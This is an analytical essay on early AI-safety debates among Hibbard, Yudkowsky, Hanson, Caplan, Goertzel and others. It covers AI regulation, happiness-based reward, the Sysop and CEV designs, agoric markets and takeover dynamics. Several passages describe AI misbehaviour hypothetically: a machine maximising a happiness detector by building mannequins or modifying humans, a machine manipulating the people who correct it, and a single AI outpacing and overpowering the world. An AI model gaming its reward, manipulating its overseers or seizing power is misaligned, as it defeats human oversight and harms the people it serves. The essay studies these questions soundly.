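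He defined the rule's two main terms, learning and happiness. A machine learned if its responses to the same inputs changed over time, which exempted most weather models. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would be the machine's reward. Developers of harmless learning systems that needed more computing power could apply for an exemption, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

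Hibbard offered two ways of enforcing the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. It could pursue several competing designs, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of all of them. In the looser version, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the project complied.

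Hibbard proposed to catch outlaws mainly through their chips. He noted that chip factories, unlike chips, were not everywhere, so a government could require them to build in a control. Any chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, governments could forbid open sales of such chips and supply them only to certified data centres. He borrowed the idea from a copyright-protection scheme that he opposed. Police would also recruit informers, since ambitious projects involve many people, some of whom take bribes or quarrel. Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

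Hibbard said that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would need to improve the plan. He also listed events that could ruin it. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build a computer that performed 10^30 operations per second. Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

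The draft met much of Yudkowsky's challenge, though that doesn't mean the rule would have made anyone safer. An inspector can measure how fast a computer runs, and a program's reward is often a separate piece of code that she can read. Checking that a machine gets its reward from an approved happiness detector is much easier than checking whether its programmers have explained morality to it honestly.

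### The limit compared with today's law

The computing limit resembles a threshold now in force in Europe. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026, mainly by postponing duties for high-risk systems, but the threshold is still 10^25.

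Hibbard's 10^15 is a speed in operations per second, whereas Europe's 10^25 is a total number of operations. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a machine running exactly at Hibbard's limit would perform about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year and take about 317 years to reach the European threshold. About 1,160 such machines could reach it in 100 days if they never stopped or waited for one another.

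Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in facilities like one he linked to, which performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, about as fast as any computer in the world at the time. His limit was 25 times higher, at 10^15, but a supercomputer passed it in 2008. He also expected chips to stop improving at around 10^12 operations per second. The graphics processor in a good phone now exceeds that, and a single Nvidia H100, released in 2022, reaches about 10^15 at the low precision that developers use to train AI. If Congress had passed the rule and never updated it, anyone training a program on one H100 would now need either a happiness detector or an exemption.

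The rule would also have missed some dangerous machines. A developer could train a model slowly on a computer just below the limit, whereas a limit on total computation would eventually apply to the model. A company could also argue that a finished language model no longer learns, because its internal settings stay fixed while people use it.

The European law deals better with the possibility of a powerful AI that needs little computing power. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, even if its training fell below the threshold. The Commission also has to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. Hibbard foresaw the problem and wrote that any strategy would have to adapt, but his draft did not say who would change its threshold.

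The enforcement powers have more in common. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Hibbard would have gone further by putting inspectors inside design teams and telling every developer what its machine must value. European law leaves a model's values largely to the company that trains it, the arrangement Hibbard feared most. It also avoids the part of his draft that Yudkowsky attacked within hours.

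### Drugs, dolls and the happiness rule

Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy the happiness rule with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people, when it would be too late to correct it. Hibbard replied on 30 May that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long term, such as families, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

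The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky, in a book chapter, used Hibbard's idea as an example of failure and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that this was contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human face.

A machine may know that mannequins are not people and still make them, because its reward depends on the happiness detector's score. Suppose the detector gives a smiling person a score of 1 and a smiling mannequin 0.9, and the materials that keep one person alive would make 1,000 mannequins. A machine that maximises the total score gets 900 points from the mannequins and 1 from the person. Yudkowsky (2006) explained in *Two draft papers* why training might not remove this fault. At first the machine cannot make mannequins,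 so nobody sees the mistake and corrects it. Once it can make them in vast numbers, their scores outweigh any human disapproval.

Hibbard (2006) pointed out in the same exchange that he had already revised the proposal in 2004, replacing the fixed detector with one that kept learning. One process would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would confirm or correct its judgements. Another would learn how to make those people happy. The change would help if people could object to the first few mannequins. However, the machine would still have a reason to influence the people whose agreement it needed. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

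In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a serious mistake, which was that an AI built on his principle would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but called it moot. His admission resembles the objection about drugs, which Schoon had also raised in 2003. Hibbard had answered then that drugs don't make people happy for long. However, a machine that could redesign people might make the effect permanent.

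If the happiness rule had become law, it would have required every powerful AI to pursue a goal that Hibbard later rejected. This illustrates Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that legislators might make a bad theory compulsory. But a government could have adopted the licences, inspectors and chip controls without prescribing what an AI should value.

Hibbard's best reply was that Yudkowsky's argument applied to any definition of values that an outsider could check. If a law sets a measurable goal, a powerful machine may satisfy the measurement in a way nobody wanted, while if the law uses a word like "good", the company can decide what it means. Yudkowsky never solved this problem for legislators, and did not think he had to, because he believed nobody could force an unwilling developer to make an AI Friendly.

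### The charge of contempt for democracy

Yudkowsky's message of 29 May also attacked the idea that elected politicians should decide. He wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy", and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He argued that people who felt that voters had given them authority would lack the humility to survive the Singularity. He added that he was not given to passing regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's design because it was "invariably fatal". In his view, this specific ban would make the world safer if a government could enforce it. Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety only by eliminating intelligence.

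In a note he added to his critique, Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of contempt for democracy, based on contempt for the general public. It reminded him of his arguments in the 1960s and 1970s with Marxists, who had also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people. He cited two messages as evidence, Yudkowsky's and one that Samantha Atkins (2003) sent on 21 May. Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, and that "the masses" did not deserve Hibbard's faith.

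Atkins's views are poor evidence of the institute's, because she does not seem to have spoken for it. In an earlier message to the Extropians, *making microsingularities*, someone signing as "samantha", probably Atkins, opposed Yudkowsky's plans for an AI that would look after everyone, partly because she thought most people would not be happy with it. Her later argument also proves little about regulation, because most drivers could not design a seat belt but could still demand safer cars and leave the details to engineers.

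The charge fits Yudkowsky's message better, though Hibbard preserved only an extract of it. Yudkowsky despised Congress as a judge of AI, but he also wanted an AI to represent the whole species, and he thought corporations that built AIs for profit were as likely to destroy the world as anyone. He wanted everyone to benefit from the decision without wanting everyone to take part in it. Hibbard thought taking part mattered too, and wrote that people who respected humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also respect it enough to seek its consent.

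A consistent libertarian should have found this persuasive, since libertarians object to anyone ruling people who have not agreed to it. Hibbard returned to the point in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005). Yudkowsky had by then proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Hibbard considered this an improvement, but asked how the proposal would stop anyone else from building a different AI. He doubted that a small nonprofit could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If one did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the computer scientist George Davida, whose encryption work the government tried to suppress after he filed for a patent in 1977. As Hibbard admitted, the government later more or less gave up suppressing such research,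 so the case also shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret.

The next year, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone but a government could enforce its design. He sent the question to the organisers of the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. Hibbard (2006) had complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of its speakers seemed likely to support regulating AI. Hughes (2006) agreed that regulation had received too little attention, and suggested inviting Gary Marchant, who had written about whether global regulation of genetics and nanotechnology works.

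### Politics or a different forecast?

Each man conceded that he would think differently if the other's forecast were right. On 10 May Yudkowsky wrote that if AIs could not rapidly improve themselves, and officials could understand the choices involved, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics". On 26 May Hibbard wrote that if the Singularity came too fast for the public to respond, regulation would be too late to matter. If they had agreed on how fast AI would improve, they would have disagreed much less about whether a law could work. The difficulty of controlling an AI's values mattered in a similar way, because it hardly matters whether a company or a parliament chooses an AI's goals unless developers can reliably make the AI pursue them.

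Most of the dispute was therefore about the future of technology. The two men's opinions of government had more influence on how they judged gaps in a plan, and help to explain why each excused his own more readily than the other's. Hibbard wanted regulation and trusted professionals to work out how to do it, while Yudkowsky wanted to build a Friendly AI and trusted himself to work out how to specify one. Yudkowsky demanded an enforceable rule from Hibbard when his own theory was, as he put it, "confessedly incomplete".

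Hibbard and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Hibbard correctly predicted that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs, and that progress would be gradual enough for legislatures to act. But he was wrong that machines would need extensive sensory experience before they could reason well, since language models learned to largely from text. Yudkowsky was right that the happiness rule was unsafe, and that developers would find it hard to control their machines' values.

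Hibbard's later career is a rough test of whether the technical disagreement explains the political one, because he took up the mathematics of AI safety but kept his political view. The title page of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) lists him at both Wisconsin and MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he told MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, that he had thought since 2001 that the largest risks from AI were political. He said it would be absurd to license automatic weapons but not the development of AI above human level. He had become more worried about how companies would influence the law. A US banking act of 1933 ran to 37 pages and its 2010 successor to 848, and he expected large numbers of lawyers, helped by the AIs that the law was meant to regulate, to make AI law more complicated still.

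The two sides had also partly swapped positions on whether anyone could slow AI down. In *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard said that slowing progress in AI capabilities was impossible because businesses, armies and medical researchers wanted more of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, thought it would be very difficult but not impossible. He suggested, among other things, getting governments to treat superintelligent machines as weapons of mass destruction, although he warned that this might start an arms race.

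## Did libertarian premises lead to their own designs for safe AI?

Hibbard wanted governments to protect people from powerful AIs. Writers in and around the Extropian circle proposed two alternatives for people who didn't trust governments to do that. One was a single benevolent AI that would make it impossible for anyone to use force against anyone else. The other was a society of many AIs that would trade with people and obey a shared law. Both proposals use the libertarian idea of a protected space that nobody may enter without permission. Which one people chose depended mainly on whether they expected power to stay spread out once somebody had built an AGI.

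### "Control freaks"

The disagreement had already appeared in the 1999 dispute over nanotechnology, after Yudkowsky said he wanted Zyvex to conquer the world. On 2 September a list member called Mark wrote that "all these control freaks" scared him most about the future. He named Yudkowsky and den Otter as the most obvious ones, and sarcastically urged everyone to help the "good guys" set up their "global surveillance utopia".

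Yudkowsky replied the same day, "That's pretty much the idea". He added that he would prefer AI to nanotechnology, and that AI would make the surveillance unnecessary. He thought the libertarian balance of force would fail once one attacker could destroy everyone else, so he believed whoever got nanotechnology first would have a responsibility to stop it from spreading "by any means necessary". He thought a war was more likely, and that at best a few people would escape and finish an AI in sealed globes "orbiting the ashes of Earth".

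Mark also had a technical objection. He worked for a company that designed computer chips, and programmers were only just starting to use features its chips had offered for years. He expected the software to take a long time however powerful the hardware became, so he found it "blatantly absurd" that intelligent AIs and nanotech weapons would surround everyone within days. If he was right, nobody would get far enough ahead to destroy everyone else, and the balance of force would survive. Two people could therefore share the same libertarian principles and disagree about world conquest because they disagreed about how long the software would take.

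### The Sysop Scenario

In *Creating Friendly AI*, less than two years later, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could hold almost total power without using it to rule anybody. He expected a hard takeoff, after which the first self-improving AI would have "nearly absolute physical power" within its reach, whatever its programmers intended. In his view, humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, so they can be free only if no human is able to interfere with them. He saw no reason for an AI to have this tendency unless somebody gave it one.

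A Friendly AI would first act as a "Transition Guide", developing nanotechnology safely and guiding humanity through the Singularity. It might then create, or become, a "Sysop" (system operator), which would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would control the use of matter much as an ordinary operating system stops one program from writing in another's memory. People could do as they liked in their own space, but nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without explicit permission. If a man tried to turn some of his own matter into a laser aimed at his neighbour's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error.

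Yudkowsky called the moral theory behind this "volition-based Friendliness". The AI would avoid causing people pain, death or change they did not want, try to prevent others from doing so, and try to fulfil people's requests. Death would be wrong only if the person didn't want to die. He thought that leaving such questions to individuals made many moral problems much simpler, though he saw that consent still needed defining. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which inspired the scenario, a citizen who goes mad can suffer for thousands of years because he is too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky asked why the citizen had not authorised it in advance.

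He also sketched a system of property in which each of the six billion people then alive could have an equal share of the solar system, and the Sysop would track ownership afterwards. Anyone who created a new person, for instance by copying himself, would have to give that person a minimum share, so that copying could not lead to poverty. He offered this only to show that the problem had a solution. The scheme is closer to left-libertarianism than to the free-market kind most Extropians favoured, because it gives everyone an equal claim to natural resources and ignores how much money anyone had before.

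The Sysop is an extreme form of minimal state. It protects people from force and otherwise leaves them alone, but it also prevents crimes that police could only punish afterward. An anarcho-capitalist would object to it even more strongly than to an ordinary minimal state, because nobody could move out of its reach.

Yudkowsky had two arguments for allowing no rivals. In Egan's novel, people live as software in many independent communities called polises. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressive polis could destroy all the others. Yudkowsky compared the arrival of new AIs to turning over cards from a deck, where sooner or later someone turns up the ace of spades. If each new AI had an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor, there would be a 63% chance of at least one among the first hundred. If defence is easier, the rulers of what he called a "hell polis" could torture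 trillions of minds, and nobody could break in to stop them.

A libertarian should take the second argument seriously, since the victims have not consented. But Yudkowsky's rule against violating consent covered every mind that anyone could create, so to prevent such crimes the Sysop would have to watch what everybody did on their own property. Yudkowsky accepted this, and expected the Sysop to stay present even on an Earth set aside for people who rejected new technology, in case someone built "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

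The argument about cards assumes that one aggressor can ruin everything. If other AIs could contain an aggressor, the argument could favour having several AIs, because a world with many might survive several bad ones, while a world with a single Sysop could not survive a bad Sysop. Yudkowsky accepted that such facts mattered. He wrote that programmers should not decide whether to have a Sysop, and that a Friendly AI would set up independent civilisations if it found that no single entity could be trusted with power. However, this leaves the decision to the entity whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

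### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later Yudkowsky was less sure that individual consent should be the basic rule. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the first powerful AI should find out what humanity would want if people understood more. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B. The full procedure applies this idea to everyone:

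1. The AI models each living person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had developed further alongside other people.
3. It checks how far to trust each prediction. It should be cautious when several outcomes are likely ("spread"), when the person's wishes contradict one another ("muddle"), or when the person as they are now would find the result hard to understand ("distance").
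4. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree. This is not a simple vote, because a strong, clear objection from 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.
5. It asks what those people would want to replace it with. They might choose another AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop safely if it found people's wishes too chaotic to predict. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He would let the programmers cancel the project before the final step, but not adjust the result to suit themselves.

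Libertarians normally require actual consent, so a thief cannot excuse himself by proving that a wiser victim would have handed over the money. Yudkowsky accepted this rule between humans. He wrote that if a hypothetical Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere for someone else's good. He thought an AI needed different precautions, because one that simply obeyed Fred might grant a wish that killed him.

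He had two main reasons for combining everyone's wishes instead of giving each person a separate protected domain. First, humanity could start with a collective system and later choose an individual one, but could not do the reverse, because under an individual system nobody would have the authority to change the basic rules. Second, a six-month-old has no plan to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something its parents would not recognise as human.

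Yudkowsky printed questions from Christian Rovner along with his own answers. Rovner was troubled that 80% of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which Yudkowsky had admitted was "a real possibility". Rovner decided that he himself must be "a pure libertarian" and said that libertarians do not impose their will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky said he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the slightest contact without consent, but was no longer sure. He conceded that his design was wrong if libertarianism was correct.

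This reply would not satisfy most libertarians, who do not think leaving people alone imposes anything on them. The claim about reversibility is also weaker than it looks, because a majority that excluded everyone else from future decisions would have taken an irreversible step too. Yudkowsky's better argument was that somebody would have to write the list of rights, and he expected that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong. Libertarians disagree about land, children and how much risk one person may impose on another, so a programmer who built in one version of libertarianism would impose it on libertarians who believed in another.

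Yudkowsky tested the fairness of his plan by imagining that al-Qaeda was building the AI. He would want its programmers to include everyone in the world in their plan and to allow for the possibility that they were badly mistaken, so he thought he should do the same. This is a good test of what an AI should do with a monopoly of power, but it does not show that anyone has the right to create that monopoly. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, people's predicted wishes are considered only after somebody has built the AI.

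### A market inside the computer

The other approach to safety began with a proposal for running computers more efficiently. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) suggested that programs on large networks should buy services from one another. They called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for marketplace. The owners of processors and storage would charge programs for using them, and each program would pass its costs on to its users, perhaps with a royalty on top.

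*Markets and Computation* describes programs that buy and sell computing resources and services from one another. Suppose a translation program pays two cents for processor time and one cent to a dictionary program, then charges its user four cents, making a profit of one cent. If a weather forecaster urgently needs the same processors, the price goes up, and the translation program can wait until night, when processor time is cheaper. No central scheduler has to decide which job matters more. The paper repeatedly quotes Hayek in support of this kind of spontaneous order. It also allows for some central planning, since very small programs would spend more on bargaining than they gained from it and would do better to join together into "firms".

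The paper's version of consent is a standard programming practice called encapsulation. One program cannot read or change what is inside another, and they exchange information only if both agree. Miller and Drexler thought that programmers had reinvented property rights by adopting it. They also noticed that a computer can make it impossible to break a rule, whereas a legal system can only punish people who break it. Yudkowsky later made the same point about the Sysop.

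Encapsulation could limit the damage an AI does. A program that starts with no access to anything, and can use only what others choose to give it, has to persuade or pay them before it can do much harm. Miller and Drexler were not trying to protect programs' freedom, and wrote that there was "no moral argument" for protecting the freedom of simple ones.

An agoric market also needs a monopoly on enforcement, because its property rights hold only if the operating system or programming language enforces them on every program. This software is much safer than a Sysop because it is simple, has no plans of its own, and can be switched off. But it controls only what happens inside the computer, so people have to rely on human law if an AGI bribes an employee or orders a virus from a laboratory.

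### Hanson's case for law

Robin Hanson thought that law could do this even if AIs became far more capable than people. In 2009 he attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he replied in a blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He argued that someone who had to move to another country would look for work, cheap goods and protection from theft, and would care much less about how its people answered surveys about their values. For the same reasons, he thought people should want robots that are as capable as possible and obey a law that both sides accept, and that the robots' values would hardly matter if they got what they wanted mainly by trading.

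Hanson compared planning for the later period, when people would have few useful skills to sell, to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people can live on their savings as long as their neighbours respect property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argued that modest savings today could keep many descendants alive if future property rights were secure, because interest rates have long been high. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century.

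One reader asked why a programmer who could make a robot obey the law would not also give it other good values. Hanson could answer that his plan needs less from the programmer. Robots would want a law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law protected people, even robots that didn't care about people would have a reason to enforce it. This is an advantage over Yudkowsky's designs, which fail if the programmers get the AI's goals wrong.

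The comparison with retirement is weaker because working people expect to grow old, whereas a robot would never expect to become human. Workers therefore have a selfish reason to protect pensions, and many of them have retired parents. People also share emotions that discourage them from robbing the old, so the safety of pensioners today is only partial evidence of the law's power.

Hanson's own premises were not straightforwardly libertarian either. He published his argument in *On liberty vs. efficiency* (2009) before an April 2009 debate with Bryan Caplan, who argued for liberty. Caplan later wrote on Econlib (2009) that he bet Hanson "still favors maximizing efficiency no matter what". The difference matters if an AI could use a pensioner's land a million times more productively than she does. A libertarian would say that taking the land is still theft. To oppose taking it, someone who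 cares only about efficiency would have to argue that secure property makes everyone richer in the long run.

Mark Miller returned to these ideas in *Gaming the Future*, a book that he, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson published online in 2022 and that Duettmann (2024) reissued in a simpler form. Its overview chapter, Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, starts by noting that people want different things and that artificial minds may want things very alien to them. It recommends voluntary cooperation because people usually agree to a deal only if they expect to benefit. It warns against "statist solutions" that concentrate the means of violence without checks, and proposes that many parties monitor one another. It also strongly emphasizes secure software such as seL4, an operating system core that its developers have mathematically proved correct. The book considers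 cryptocurrency a useful testing ground for such software because thieves soon destroy anything insecure.

Voluntary deals can still hurt people who take no part in them. For example, if one AI sells another the design for a deadly virus, both may benefit from the deal. The book proposes better defence and mutual monitoring, but these work only while those monitoring are strong enough to act on what they find. The overview concedes that a "winner-takes-all arms race" could decide the future instead.

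### When property law stops protecting the weak

Suppose that humanity and nine AIs own everything, with 10 units of wealth each, and that wealth is the same as fighting power. They have all agreed to defend anyone whose property is attacked. If one AI tries to rob humanity, it will lose, because it has 10 units against 90. Humanity's own strength makes little difference. If humanity had only 1 unit and each AI had 11, the attacker would still be outmatched 89 to 11. Each of the other AIs has a reason to punish theft even if it doesn't like people, because it could be the next victim.

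This protection ends when one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Suppose one AI starts with 10 units and doubles its power every month, while everyone else's power doubles every year. It would overtake the rest of the world in about three and a half months. If its power doubled every six months instead, it would need just over three years, which might be long enough for the others to copy its methods or unite against it.

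Several AIs could also break the law together. Six of them would have 60 units against 40, and if they divided humanity's property equally, each would go from 10 units to about 11.7. But they would have shown everyone that a majority can rob a minority. Any of the six that thought it had more than a one in seven chance of losing everything in a later robbery would do better to keep the law. They would also have to plan the theft without anyone reporting them.

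The AIs might think that risk much smaller if humans were an obviously separate group, because they could tell themselves that robbing humans set no precedent for robbing one another. Hanson's plan would therefore be safer if people and AIs used the same courts and owned businesses together. A separate legal system for AIs would clearly divide the two groups, making it easier to deny humans the law's protection.

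### Can one project outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about whether any project could get so far ahead. Their collected debate runs to more than fifty chapters and is mainly about "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden and enormous rise in one AI's abilities.

Hanson thought that most useful ability comes from a vast stock of separate innovations that people in many places have built up and copied from one another. Radically new designs for a mind would be rare and would add little to this stock. An AI project would therefore depend on the rest of the economy for most of what it knew, and its competitors would soon learn whatever it discovered. On this view, the leading AI might grow rich, but it would not become more powerful than everyone else combined.

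In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that a few deep insights into the design of minds mattered more than accumulated knowledge, and that a well-designed AI could learn what it needed from a small team of programmers and a large pool of electronic data. A reader objected that self-improvement might soon stop, because a program could learn to speed up one kind of instruction throughout its own code and then find nothing else to improve. Yudkowsky replied that he had made this point about programs that optimise their own code, but his forecast was about an AI with much more general abilities.

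Yudkowsky expected the AI's rise to be fast by human standards but did not insist that it would take only a week. He thought his argument would hold even if it took two years. A processor running at two gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years. Another participant asked what the team would do if an insider threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals.

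Hanson also objected that many people would see an attempt to take over the world as "an act of war against them", even if the AI followed a fair procedure that took account of everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who seizes all of it. This is true, but Hanson's complaint was that one group would have taken control without asking anyone.

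By then Yudkowsky firmly rejected programming an AI with libertarianism, socialism or any other set of principles. He still called himself "strongly individualistic", and his libertarian leanings influenced what he hoped a benevolent superintelligence would choose to do. He pictured it setting up better rules for the world, fading into the background and finally disappearing. But he thought he was not entitled to program this in, and his design left the choice to humanity's combined wishes.

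They disagreed less about politics than this suggests. Hanson allowed that people might want a single ruling power if they could choose its character, but he feared the total war that might be needed to create one. Yudkowsky thought that rivals without a common ruler would waste much of the universe on defence and on racing one another for resources. The law Hanson relied on will not protect anyone from a project that can outpace the rest of the world. But if no project can do that, trying to build a Sysop is unnecessary and might provoke the war Hanson feared.

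Progress since 2008 has looked more like Hanson's forecast, because several companies have trained models of similar ability and learned from one another's methods. Those models also needed enormous amounts of data that other people had produced. But this does not rule out a later FOOM, since AIs have only recently begun to do much of the research used to build their successors.

### Caplan and hostile governments

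In March 2016 Caplan answered four claims in which Yudkowsky had summed up the case for worrying about AI. He agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice and that an AI could harm people without hating them, and he accepted Yudkowsky's example of a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. But he thought Hanson had won the argument about FOOM, and he saw no reason to expect AIs to gain ability very quickly. He said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. Companies were running driverless taxis in several American cities well before then, so he underestimated how quickly at least one kind of AI would progress.

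Caplan thought it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because "many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". He found this no scarier than the hostile governments that already existed. He was even slightly reassured by the thought of AIs playing a larger part in nuclear politics, given how often human error and passion had affected it.

As one reader pointed out, Caplan had already accepted the example of the paperclip machine, which becomes dangerous without any government wanting it to. Caplan could reply that such a machine will not become powerful enough to matter, but then his case rests on that forecast rather than on his opinion of governments. His comparison with existing governments also leaves out that dictators have always been limited by their need for soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A government with obedient AIs would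 need far fewer of them.

His warning is still a serious objection to the Sysop. A government that expected one AI to control everything would have a strong reason to seize the project or build its own first. Caplan offered no design for a safe AI, but his argument would favour keeping AI out of any single government's control, as *Gaming the Future* also recommends.

### New arguments for many AIs, and against relying on them

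The closest recent successor to Hanson's proposal comes from two legal scholars, Salib and Goldstein (2026). They argue that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which betrayal means disabling or destroying the other side. They propose that AIs, like corporations, should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think that a right not to be harmed would do little by itself, but that these economic rights would let both sides profit from many small deals over a long time.

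A simple game shows how this could work. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose trade adds 4 points for each side as long as both stay peaceful. Peace is then worth 7 points to each, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If trade were worth less than 2 points to the AIs, they would once again do better by attacking, whatever the other side did. This is likely to happen if AIs learn to do everything that people can sell them, so the proposal looks most useful in the years before they do.

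"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI attacked them or became dominant. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. This is a problem for Hanson's retirement plan, because AIs could respect every legal property right while people lost their influence over the law.

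Other researchers have returned to markets as a way to control many AIs. In "Distributional AGI Safety" (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence may first appear in networks of specialised agents that work together, rather than in one machine. They propose letting these agents trade in restricted markets with audits, reputation records and human oversight. Like Miller and Drexler's market, this one would need someone to control the platform and enforce its rules on every agent.

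## Do political commitments predict attitudes to risk across AGI builders?

Libertarians around the Extropian movement produced opposite designs for a safe AI, so their politics did not determine what they thought safety required. Their politics may still have influenced how well they expected AGI to turn out and whether they wanted governments to control it. Comparing people who worked on AGI before 2020 is one way to find out. Ben Goertzel is the most informative case because he disliked the Extropians' politics but shared most of their hopes.

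### An anarcho-socialist among the Extropians

In May 2026, Shapira asked Goertzel about the Extropians in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel recalled that they annoyed him at first because they "all seemed to be right-wing political libertarians", while he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist". Anarcho-socialists distrust both a powerful state and an economy run by private owners. His memory of his politics in the 1990s may be unreliable, but what he wrote in 2000 supports it.

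Much of that essay is about Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, who had left the Soviet Union illegally and thought government was almost entirely evil. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Goertzel later learned that this was a variation on Max More's frequent argument that air is polluted because nobody owns it. Goertzel imagined future despots selling air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and quoting Extropian writings to justify it. He found the idea that the poor would do best without a government plausible but wrong. Libertarians wrote so little about how wealth would reach the poor that he wondered how seriously they took the idea.

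Goertzel was as angry as the Extropians at governments that stopped people from experimenting on their own minds and bodies. He objected to the Extropians' lack of compassion more than to their distrust of the state. He noticed that Chislenko was always generous in person and gave his ideas away online. If Chislenko's stated politics was a poor guide to how he treated people, other people's politics may be a poor guide to how they would build AGI.

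In an essay that IEET published in December 2010, Goertzel described a society he had invented at 19. People would form independent city-states, and a central government would collect a low tax, protect the environment and stop city-states from imprisoning their residents or robbing one another. He thought this had something in common with libertarianism but differed from it because the government would guarantee everyone an equal right to form a city-state. The difference is fairly small, since Nozick's defence of the minimal state, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), ends with a similar world of voluntary communities.

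The difference is larger in his early writing on AI. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) compared two futures. In one, an "AI Big Brother" would rule humanity, keep the peace and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. In the other, an "AI Buddha" would improve itself freely while trying to increase happiness, growth and choice. He tentatively preferred the second. But where two beings' wishes conflicted, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth in the universe. A libertarian would reject this rule because it could allow someone to take a neighbour's house if he would enjoy it more than the owner does.

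### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for a time, and in 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In October 2010, readers who shared the institute's views filled the comments on his blog with hopes that his project would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel answered with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

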